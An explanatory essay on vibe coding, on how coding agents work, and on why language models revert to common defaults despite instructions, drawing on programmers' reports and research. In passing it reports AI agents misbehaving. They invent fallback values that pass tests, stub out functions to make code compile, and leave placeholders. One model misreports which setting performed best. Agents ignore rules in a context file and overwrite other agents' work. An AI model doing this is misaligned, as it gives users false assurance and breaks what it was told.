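# Vibe coding with language models: why they depart from instructions and when delegating code to them pays

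## What vibe coding is and how a coding agent works

Vibe coding is making software by telling a language model what the program should do, running the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and an experienced programmer, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, reproduced the full post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list a month later.

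Karpathy was describing his own habits. He dictated requests aloud to Composer, the model-driven part of the code editor Cursor, and asked for things as small as halving the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the line himself. He pressed "Accept All" on every change and had stopped reading the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. When the program threw an error, he pasted the message back without comment, which usually fixed it. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he could no longer follow it without reading it for a while. He said the approach mostly worked, but endorsed it only as "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

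Later accounts soon dropped the limit. By 27 February Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who cannot write Python, was using the term for building apps by typing prompts. One of his apps suggested what to pack for his son's lunch based on the contents of his fridge. A month later Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) explained the term to business readers as making apps "by merely writing prompts". Neither account depends on whether anyone reads the resulting code. The loosest sense goes only slightly further and covers any programming with AI.

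Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, dated 21 May 2026, uses the term in its narrow sense, for someone who prompts, tries the program out and prompts again without ever looking at the code. He considers "forget that the code even exists" the key phrase in Karpathy's post. People also use the term loosely for programmers who let a model write all their code and then review it closely, which Fowler calls agentic programming. He describes this change in meaning with an older term, semantic diffusion, which is when a word's meaning weakens as it spreads among people who never read the original definition.

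Karpathy arrived at nearly the same phrase, agentic engineering, in February 2026. stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026) quotes his explanation that "99% of the time" the programmer directs and oversees agents that write the code, instead of writing it directly. Osmani's *Agentic Engineering* (2026) took up the term that same week and described the discipline he thought it implied. The programmer writes a plan first, reviews the model's changes as strictly as a colleague's, tests relentlessly, and accepts no module they cannot explain. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports his later remarks that vibe coding raises the floor of what anyone can make, while agentic engineering tries to go faster and still keep the professional standard.

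The term "vibe coding" is more useful in its narrow sense, accepting a model's code without reading it, because reading the code takes much of the time and provides much of the protection. Reading gives the programmer a chance to catch problems that a trial run doesn't show, while a programmer who skips it can judge the code only by how the program behaves. Fowler lists problems that may go unnoticed: leaked credentials, wrong results that look right, and poor code so tangled that even a model later struggles to change it. If one word covers coding both with and without review, it becomes easy to attribute the speed of one practice to the methods of the other. Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, similarly argues that programmers need a word for unreviewed, prototype-quality code.

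The boundary is blurry in practice, though. In a March 2025 reply, reprinted in Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, Karpathy wrote that he rarely vibe coded completely and more often still looked at the code. So the term better describes how someone works on a particular piece of code than what kind of programmer they are.

### What the model does

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that each have a number. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the phrase "the cat sat on the", which turns into six integers beginning 3086, 9059. Given the sequence so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and here "mat" gets most of it. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. For a prompt c and a continuation of n tokens, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

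P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A model writes a Python program in the same way, one token at a time. Unless they retrain the model, users can steer it almost only by changing c.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main parts. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token over an enormous body of text and code. In a 2024 post collected in Willison's *31 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, Karpathy compared this task to a closed-book exam in reciting passages from the internet after seeing their first few words. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

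Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. DeepSeek's developers used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. By December 2025 Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning against automatically checkable results a major new stage of training. Code suits this method because a set of tests returns a pass or fail. But if two versions of a program both pass, they get the same score, even if the user would have preferred one of them.

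The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so chat software stores the conversation and resends all of it each time, with labels that mark who wrote which part. The conversation must fit within the context window, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines as the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use in one call. When a long session nears that limit, the surrounding program replaces the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic, in *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

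### From model to agent

A coding agent is a model plus a harness, which is the program that supplies the model's tools, manages its input and controls what it may do. Anthropic likewise describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness.

Harnesses can be very small. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It limits cost and the number of steps, and has one tool, which runs shell commands, while Claude Code has 43 tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from software projects, Mini-SWE-Agent's results fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the systems ran on different models at different dates. Most of the extra code in the larger harnesses seems to handle safety,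 recovery from failure and cost control.

A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The turn ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Bolin notes that one turn may involve hundreds of tool calls. This way, the harness automatically returns error messages to the model, which Karpathy did by hand in February 2025.

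### One request, step by step

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a small job on a task manager that uses Flask, a Python toolkit for web services. The user wants a new endpoint, an address at which the program answers requests. Given a project number and a task number, the endpoint should return the task's details as JSON, a plain-text format for data.

The harness sends the model a lot of other text before that request. According to Bolin, the prompt in OpenAI's agent Codex starts with a system message, which OpenAI's server controls, along with descriptions of the tools and the instructions that ship with the program. A message about permissions follows, covering which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first. The user's standing instructions and a note of the current folder come next, and the typed request comes last. Each message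 has a role, and system ranks above developer, which ranks above user.

A project's standing instructions are usually written in a context file. AGENTS.md is the common format, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. A typical file gives the commands for running the tests and rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". If two of these files conflict, the one closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's typed request overrides both. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and by November 2026 could read AGENTS.md instead.

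A rule in such a file is more text in c, so it shifts the probabilities, often by a lot, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Codex and Claude Code both pass the standing instructions to the model with the rank of a user message, and Anthropic says Claude Code places them straight after the system prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". For anything that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

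Given this prompt, the model might first output a request for a list of files, then a request for the text of the files that handle existing tasks and the file that defines a task. The harness returns the text. The model then outputs requests to create a file with the new endpoint and to run the tests. The tests fail, perhaps because nothing connects the new file to the rest of the program. The failure message goes into the prompt, the model outputs an edit to add the missing line, and the tests pass on the second run. The model then writes a short message that the endpoint is ready.

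A line in that new file returns the task's identifier, either as a number, 1, or as text, "1". The user didn't specify which, and the tests that Zhu and colleagues wrote accept both. The model still has to choose one, because it must generate some next token. A model's default is what it does when no instruction settles the matter.

A vibe coder will probably never learn that there was a choice between the number 1 and the text "1", because the two look alike on the screen. The difference may show up months later, when another program compares them and they are not equal.

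### Measuring a default

Zhu and colleagues measured defaults by deleting every existing endpoint, so that the agents had nothing to copy, and running each agent repeatedly on fresh copies of the project. A version counted as an agent's default if the agent produced it in more than half of its sessions. They tested six choices, including how to spell a field's name (project_id or projectId) and how to report a missing record. Four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, had the same default as one another on all six. For the identifier, they all defaulted to the number. Such close agreement between rival companies' models most likely comes from something they share. The obvious candidate is the large amount of public code that their training data has in common, though the experiment did not test for that.

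Agents also seem to have defaults in larger choices, such as which ready-made libraries to use. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined the libraries in code changes that agents proposed to shared projects. The TypeScript code often used React and Next, and the Python code often used NumPy and pandas, much as human programmers do in each language. This is weaker evidence of a default, because many of the projects may have used those libraries before an agent worked on them.

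Agents can also abandon their defaults very easily. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite version, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials, partly because the task description told them to follow the project's conventions. The location of the examples also mattered a great deal. The agents adopted the opposite version in 347 of 360 trials when only the three files about tasks used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three files about projects did.

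Written rules also worked well. The researchers made all the existing code conflict with what the user wanted, then added a sentence that stated the wanted version and gave it priority. With that sentence, two agents tested on two of the six choices produced working code in the wanted form in 59 of 60 trials. With a code snippet but no such sentence, they did so in 38 trials, and with no guidance, in none. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the context file raised the count from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. These were easy cases, though, because there was only one rule, its priority was explicit, and either version of the code would have worked. A rule may be less effective when it competes with many others or with a much stronger habit.

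Agents now take on much bigger jobs than one endpoint. In February 2026 Karpathy said that they "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically had worked since. In April he described OpenAI's best Codex model working for an hour to restructure an entire code base. By November 2026 Claude Code was starting its interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier checks most actions in the background, instead of the user being asked to approve them.

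That makes three questions more pressing. Why do models revert to common ways of writing code when a user has asked for something else, as Karpathy found in 2025 with his unusual nanochat project? When does delegating a job save more time than it takes to explain it and to check and repair the result? And what do people lose when they accept code they do not understand?

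## Reports from programmers: where models insisted on the usual way and where delegation worked

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a set of programs for training a small language model and talking to it on a web page. Gizmodo reported that the code was about 8,000 lines long and could produce a working chatbot within hours for as little as $100. Karpathy, who had coined "vibe coding" eight months earlier, wrote almost all of it by hand, using autocomplete to finish lines he had started. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". He suspected that the project was too unlike the code in their training data.

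The same month, in *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy for an example. Karpathy chose the way nanochat keeps eight GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training) working on one model.

### Eight GPUs and a missing container

Training changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. According to Willison, the model that nanochat produces has about 561 million of them. At each step the program measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. A part of the program called the optimizer then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

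Eight GPUs can share this work. Each holds a copy of the model and reads a different part of the batch, so each arrives at a different gradient. If every GPU applied its own, the eight copies would drift apart. The GPUs therefore have to exchange their gradients and use the average for every copy:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

PyTorch, the toolkit nanochat is built on, has a standard way to do this, called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). The programmer puts the model inside a DDP container, which automatically starts exchanging gradients while the GPUs are still calculating them. Karpathy instead wrote his own routine, which exchanges the gradients inside the optimizer's step.

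The models kept suggesting that he use DDP. His optimizer already averaged the gradients across the eight GPUs, so DDP would at best have averaged them again, which changes nothing. But this is only clear from the optimizer's code. In most programs, running a model on eight GPUs without DDP would be a bug, and the models kept treating nanochat as one of those programs.

Karpathy also disliked the models' habit of adding try-catch statements, which intercept an error and run other code instead of letting the program stop. He had built nanochat on assumptions he knew and accepted, so he regarded this protection as bloat, suited to a large commercial product. The models also repeatedly used deprecated functions, which a toolkit's maintainers have replaced and advise against using. He could clean all this up, but then the agents no longer saved him anything.

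Karpathy found it tedious even to type out what he wanted in English. He could instead go to the right place in the code and type a few letters, and autocomplete would supply the rest, because the position and those letters already gave most of the information.

It is less clear how far the models were disobeying instructions. Karpathy said they "couldn't get past" his missing container, which suggests he corrected them more than once, but he didn't say what written rules he had given them or which versions of Claude and Codex he had used. The interview is better evidence that models drift towards the standard pattern in unusual code than that they break explicit rules to do so.

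### The two parts he did delegate

Karpathy delegated parts of the same project to a model. He partly vibe coded the report generator, which he described as closer to boilerplate (routine code that looks much the same in every project). He also used a model to write the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, in Rust. He was fairly new to the language, but he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood.

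These two jobs were safe to delegate for different reasons. A report generator is a common sort of program, and a mistake in it does little harm. A faulty tokenizer could spoil everything after it, but its faults are easy to detect because the Rust and Python versions should return the same integers for the same text. The gradient routine had neither advantage. Few programs handle gradients that way, and a mistake can leave the program running normally while it trains a slightly worse model.

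Familiarity with the language mattered less than one might expect. Karpathy delegated the tokenizer, even though he knew its language less well, because he had a way to find out whether the model was wrong. He kept the part he could write himself.

Lack of knowledge did not fully explain the models' trouble with Karpathy's code. When he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste the whole repository into GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, and ask it questions. He found the answers surprisingly good compared with a year earlier. Patel asked why the models couldn't add techniques from published papers. Karpathy replied that they knew the techniques but not how to fit them into his code, with its custom parts and assumptions.

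### The same complaint from other programmers

Nordmann (2025), in *LLMs*, reported something closer to plain disregard of instructions three months before nanochat came out. He had spent weeks using Claude, Cursor and similar tools to build the first version of a startup's product. When he specified TypeScript, which is JavaScript with declared data types, and Zustand, a small library for holding an application's data, the model would build a pure JavaScript interface instead. When he asked for a particular architecture, it would rebuild Redux, an older and better-known library for the same purpose as Zustand, from scratch.

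Nordmann restructured about 60% of the models' code to keep the quality acceptable, and two out of every three of his commits (saved sets of changes) were such repairs. He had seen much less restructuring with human teams, even junior ones. He still thought using the models was worthwhile for an early product, because he could generate ten approaches in an hour, see which felt right to use, and fix the structure afterwards.

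His account is more direct than Karpathy's because he says he had specified the design, but it is less detailed. He describes typical requests and results without showing a prompt or naming a model version, so a reader can't tell whether the specification was in the models' context each time, or how many other requirements came with it.

The try-catch habit does more damage when the fallback code returns an invented value. A post on the forum LessWrong gives a short example of a function that queries a database for a number and, if the query fails, logs a warning and returns 0. The rest of the program can't distinguish a 0 stored in the database from a 0 returned because the connection dropped for a moment. If the number is a price, a shop may charge its customers nothing. The function is also more likely to pass a test than one that stops with an error, even if the query has never worked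 because of a typo.

The post's author blames training that penalises crashes and failed tests. The author gives coding agents a standing instruction to fail early and visibly, pass errors up to whatever called the function, and never make up a default value. One reader suggested then telling the model to review its changes and replace any placeholder with a descriptive error. In that reader's experience, models often miss an instruction while writing and then catch the mistake when they check.

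The complaint persists with newer models. *The Coming Loop* (June 2026) describes models that notice a local failure and add a local defence. The essay argues that handling every malformed record is the wrong repair in software that stores important data. Its author thought that hands-off sessions with Claude Fable, a much stronger model than any Nordmann had, produced worse code than the author's own work with agents the previous autumn. The essay attributes this to the agent now running for half an hour or more without a person stepping in. This judgement reflects one programmer's taste, as the essay admits, but it is a reason to doubt that more capable models automatically write tidier code.

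Alberto Fortin, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, had a different problem in 2025 when he was moving his company's system to the programming language Go and the database ClickHouse, both new to him. According to the opening of his account, reproduced on the site Conffab, he acted as a product manager rather than an engineer and worked out a plan with Claude. He looked at results as they came but, in a hurry to build, never sat down to review the code.

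Willison (2025), in *After months of coding with LLMs*, quotes Fortin on what he found in the code. Two files with similar names in the same directory provided nearly the same service, and the same parameter was "WebAPIprovider" in one and "webApi" in the other. Several files redeclared the same method, and different parts of the program read the same configuration file in different ways. Fortin compared the code to the work of ten fairly junior developers who could not see what the others were doing.

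Here the code lacked any consistent way of doing things, and no instruction like those about DDP or Redux was involved. Agents pick up conventions from existing code, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but an agent that never opened the first service file had nothing to copy when it wrote the second. Running the program also doesn't reveal such duplicates if both copies work.

The problems with delegated code show up later, when something needs fixing. In *Why I'm Dialing Back My LLM Usage*, Fortin (2025) recalled that he thought he was a week from finishing, but a small new error took two more weeks. When he gave the error to the model, its fix would partly work and break something else. By July he was planning on his own, giving models only small jobs, and fixing bugs himself, which he found much faster once he understood the code.

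### Davis's two projects

A. Jesse Jiryu Davis, an engineer who had moved into research, tried to hand all his coding to AI on two personal projects in late 2025. The first was to make a web application from a Python script that he had developed over several years to schedule Zen retreats. He used GPT-5 mini, the default in his editor. It did well on the web page and on setting up Google's cloud services, and he then read the Python.

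Davis hated it. The model wrote comments that repeated what the code already made plain, and it handled errors in ways that hid them. A function to square a number would print a message and return 0 if it received no number. Davis wrote a file of instructions against this, but it seemed to have no effect. He later learned he had put the file in the wrong place for his editor's agent, so the rules had probably never reached the model. When he put the request directly into his prompts, the model dropped the check but added a comment saying so.

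For the second project he wanted an assistant that would read his goals, task list and time records and suggest what to work on next. He chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, and an updated editor with separate agents for planning and coding. He answered the planning agent's questions for 20 minutes. The coding agent then wrote 2,800 lines of Python in 30 files in a few minutes, and the parts that fetched his data worked the first time. The program crashed when he asked it to postpone a meeting, because the agent had left that function as a stub, an empty placeholder. He told the agent to look at the error in the terminal and fix it. After a few hours of this he had the program he had imagined and had hardly looked at the code.

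Davis concluded that he should give high-level instructions and stay out of the way. He may be right, but he changed the model, the editor and the job along with his own behaviour. He also stopped looking for the fault that had annoyed him, so the 2,800 lines may be full of redundant comments and hidden errors without his knowing. That may not matter much for a personal assistant with one user.

### Karpathy changes his mind

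In the October interview, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and that he expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports a January 2026 post in which he estimated that he had gone from 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming.

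New models had arrived in between. *November Inflection* (2026) dates the jump to the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In February, Karpathy credited the models' "significantly higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity", which he said let them get through long tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

He still had complaints about style in the January post. He said that models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut the code down at once when he questioned it. They also removed comments they didn't seem to understand, even when the comments were unrelated to the task. A few simple attempts to prevent all this with rules in CLAUDE.md did not stop it. He advised anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk", but still called the change a huge net improvement.

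So in about three months he reversed his view of whether agents were worth using, though much of his description of their faults stayed the same. An agent can be well worth using even if it departs from the way its user wants code written, as long as its useful work outweighs the effort of correcting it.

By March agents were improving nanochat itself. Karpathy set up a system called autoresearch, in which an agent changes the training code, runs an experiment and keeps the changes that help. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to Latent Space, the improvements together cut the time a larger model needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Karpathy later pointed the agent to a related project for ideas, and it then added new components to the model's design and brought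 the time down to 1.65 hours.

Five months earlier, this code had seemed too unusual for agents. The models had improved since then, but the task had also changed. In October, Karpathy wanted code in his own style, which only he could judge. In autoresearch, the agents had to lower a number that was measured after every attempt.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, also applied a variant of the method to Liquid, a program his company uses to build web pages from templates. Willison reports that this made Liquid's main operation 53% faster.

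### Porting Bun

The largest of these successes is the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig in 2021. In May 2026, agents under his supervision converted all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes the work and discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

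Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers must release memory when the program has finished with it. If the code releases it too early or twice, the program may crash, and if the code never releases it, memory slowly fills up. In Rust, many of these mistakes cause compiler errors, and the program can't be built until the programmer fixes them. Sumner said, "Compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide." He had considered a strict style guide for the Zig code, but someone would have had to enforce it.

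He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. The resulting guide was 600 lines long, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. Some of its rules went against usual Rust practice. They banned tokio, a very common library for handling many network connections at once, and Rust's async functions, which usually go with it, because Bun already had its own code for that work. A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory.

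After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Once, they caught code that compiled without errors but released a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and then released it again.

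The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of it worked. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Once the code compiled, they ran Bun's existing tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once he had confirmed that the tests were actually running and every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

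When Sumner asked for every part to compile, the agents put stubs in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Early on, agents also overwrote one another's work by running commands that affected the whole project. An instruction never to use those commands was enough to get the work going again. For tests that could exhaust the machine's memory, Sumner had the operating system enforce limits instead of relying on instructions.

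Like Karpathy's decision to leave out DDP, the guide's bans on tokio and async functions ruled out the usual approach, but this time the agents seem to have complied. Unlike the nanochat agents, each had a Zig file showing the structure Sumner wanted and reviewers who checked every file it wrote against the guide. Sumner doesn't say how often first drafts broke the rules, so it's hard to tell how well the written rules would have worked without the reviewers.

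### Why a port is unusually well specified

Most requests for software leave many choices open, like the one between 1 and "1" in the task manager. A port leaves far fewer, because the new program only has to behave as the old one does, even in cases nobody thought to specify. Bun's tests could check this directly because they were written in TypeScript, so the same tests ran on both versions. Karpathy was in the same position with his tokenizer, on a much smaller scale.

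In another port, the check was even stricter. The developer of the web browser Ladybird used Claude Code and Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, and required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. According to the developer's account, quoted by Willison, porting about 25,000 lines took two weeks instead of several months. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

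Tests cover only the cases someone wrote down, though. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old Bun and broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the agents used Rust's debug_assert! for Zig's assert. Both check that something is true, but Zig always runs the code inside the statement, while Rust leaves the statement and everything inside it out of the release build. The code inside this one added a file to the list that Bun refreshes during development, so that step worked in test builds and silently stopped working in the release build.

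Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the original 2,048, with a comment saying that the real value would come in a later phase. It never did, and the limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The mistake resembles the invented 0 in the database example, and it got past over a million checks and two reviewers per file.

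But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the work, and says that Bun would never have spent a year on it. The time saved is therefore hypothetical and depends on his estimate.

Sumner could not have read all of the million new lines in 11 days, but he was not vibe coding in the narrow sense. He read many of the lines beside the Zig originals, checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and changed their instructions when they weren't. Gergely thinks that anyone repeating the exercise needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how it will turn out.

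A port also copies a program as it stood on one day. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, looked at agents' Rust rewrites of it. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, he counted 185,000 lines of C turned into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. In that time the original project had fixed a little over 200 bugs, and the rewrites had none of those fixes. He asked whether the rewrites would keep up with the original.

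### One project, one model and two verdicts

On 6 February 2026 Yuchen Jin of the University of Washington reported that he had let two agents optimise nanochat overnight. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cut the training time from 174.42 minutes to 171.40 with a series of small changes, and Jin concluded that models could do this kind of AI engineering work. Karpathy answered that he had tried to use them this way and "basically failed".

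He wouldn't rely on a model to notice or mention that some compiler settings speed up training by 1% but add half an hour of preparation. He also thought a model might save time by removing a step that keeps certain numbers more precise, without running the experiment needed to show that this is safe. Opus had reported one setting as the best when its own table showed that another was better. It had also ignored the style rules in his CLAUDE.md file and, when he asked, listed every rule it had broken. *a quiet day*, a newsletter's record of the same exchange, adds that he still found the models useful with oversight.

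Jin and Karpathy were working on the same code in the same period, and both used Opus. They may disagree partly because they judged the results by different standards. Jin wanted a shorter run, while Karpathy also cared about hidden drawbacks and whether he could trust the explanation. Other programmers don't state their standards in their reports, so the same code may count as a success in one report and a failure in another.

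One report like these is enough to establish that something can happen, and it supplies detail that a survey or benchmark would lose. Karpathy's missing container shows how a sensible standard practice becomes a mistake in an unusual program. Sumner's port shows that agents can translate half a million lines of working software when there are enough independent checks on their work.

These reports can't show how often models insist on the usual way or how often delegation works. People write about sessions that delighted or infuriated them, and rarely blog about a rule that a model simply followed. The reports also can't separate the model's effect on the outcome from the effects of the task and the user. Davis at first believed that GPT-5 mini was ignoring his instructions file, but it's more likely that he had saved the file in the wrong place. If he hadn't corrected his post, it would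 still read as another report of a model ignoring instructions.

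## Why a default can outweigh an instruction

Nordmann's models rebuilt Redux even though the instruction "Use Zustand" is short and clear. Most likely, an instruction makes the model's usual approach less probable without ruling it out. If that approach was very probable to begin with, the model still sometimes produces it.

### How the preference forms

For every token in pretraining, the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 99 of every 100 programs with a certain kind of opening continue in the usual way, and that the model gives this continuation a probability of q. The average penalty is

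−0.99 log q − 0.01 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.99. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, whether or not the usual way is the better one.

When ten models wrote Prim's algorithm, a well-known method for connecting all the points of a network with links of the lowest total weight, their programs fell into a fast group of four and a slow group of six. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, found that each group ran at about the speed of a known implementation. This is consistent with the models reconstructing code from their training data, though timings alone can't prove it.

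Post-training can strengthen a model's habit of writing the usual version of a piece of code. If the model nearly always writes that version, nearly all the rewards in reinforcement learning go to it, even if an unusual version would pass the same tests. But post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which is why written rules have any effect.

Further training can also create a default that pretraining left out. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two small models with the same basic design. The smaller one, trained mostly on code and technical text, produced correctly formed tool requests by default. The larger one, trained mostly on web text, gave the token that opens such a request a probability below 1 in 1,000, even after a training phase on tool use. About three hours of better-chosen training then raised that probability above 99%. The two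 models also differed in size and training time, so the comparison only suggests that the mix of training data determined the original default.

### The odds, with made-up numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model can write something in two ways and, without instructions, is 99 times as likely to choose the usual one. The odds of the requested version are then 1 to 99. Now suppose an instruction multiplies those odds by 1,000:

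odds = (1/99) × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

probability = 10.1 / (1 + 10.1) ≈ 91%

If the model had no preference, the odds would start at 1 to 1, and the same instruction would raise them to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. To reach that probability against the 99-to-1 default, the instruction would have to multiply the odds by 99,000.

The gap widens when a rule applies in many places. If the model has a 91% chance of following the rule at each of 20 independent choices, its chance of following it every time is about 15% (0.91²⁰). With a 99.9% chance at each choice, that rises to about 98% (0.999²⁰). A user who finds a violation may conclude that the model ignored the rule, even though at the 91% rate it would follow the rule in about 18 of the 20 places on average.

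Real choices affect one another, though. Each line the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next, and agents readily copy the code around them, as Zhu and colleagues found. Each choice, whether it follows the requested style or not, therefore makes similar choices more likely. If all 20 choices went the same way, the chance of full compliance would be 91%, the same as for one choice. With these odds, the true figure probably lies between 15% and 91%.

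Failures also cluster by task. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models twelve programming tasks with six rules each and attributed 36 violations to the models' defaults. All 36 came from two of the tasks, both involving styling a web page.

Some evidence suggests that preferences and prompts combine by multiplying odds, or equivalently by adding the logarithms of those odds (log-odds). In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to continue in that style. They also altered its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A formula that added the effects of the starting preference, the examples and the alteration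 in log-odds predicted the model's behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Each further example counted for less than the one before. But the experiments used examples rather than a written rule, and none involved code.

A closer test of instructions supports the general idea but not a fixed multiplier. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of answers when it had less than a 20% chance of appearing without the ban, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%.

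But questions with equally strong defaults gave very different results. Among questions where the word had at least an 80% chance by default, the ban cut its probability by 0.90 on average where it worked and by only 0.19 where it failed. Some of that gap is expected, because a ban counts as failing only if the word stayed likely. But in 27% of failures the ban made the word more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the word. So the multiplier of 1,000 in the example would vary from prompt to prompt, and could even fall below 1.

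Rana also looked at where in the model the ban took effect. Successes and failures looked alike until the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. To test whether these layers mattered, Rana copied activations from a run without the ban into the run with it. This changed nothing in the early layers, but in the last layer it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in cases where the ban had worked, which undid much of the ban's effect.

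### Prompt against memory

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested a similar conflict in code. They had three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, solve short Python problems. They then picked a function or operator (a symbol such as +) from each solution and repeated the problem with a false statement about it. The statement was either that Python had removed it, or that a function now had a replacement with a new name and identical behaviour. If the new solution still used the old feature, the model had relied on its memory rather than the statement.

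| Claim in the prompt | 1B: used only the old feature | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| Operator removed | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Function replaced | 83% | 76% | 52% |

The models usually relied on memory instead of following the prompt. The largest model followed the prompt more often than the smallest, but even when it had a ready-made replacement, it used the new function alone in 26% of answers and both the old and new functions in another 14%.

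The same models also answered factual questions after reading a false answer. When the prompt gave the wrong capital for a country, the largest model repeated it less than 1% of the time. When the prompt named the wrong winner of an Olympic event, a much more obscure fact, the model repeated it 77% of the time. This matches the odds calculation, which predicts that the same kind of statement will easily overturn a weak memory but not a strong one.

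These figures probably overstate how often a model would break a real rule. The prompts made a false claim about Python, and a model trained on millions of Python programs has strong evidence against it. A rule like "Don't use this function" makes no factual claim for that evidence to contradict.

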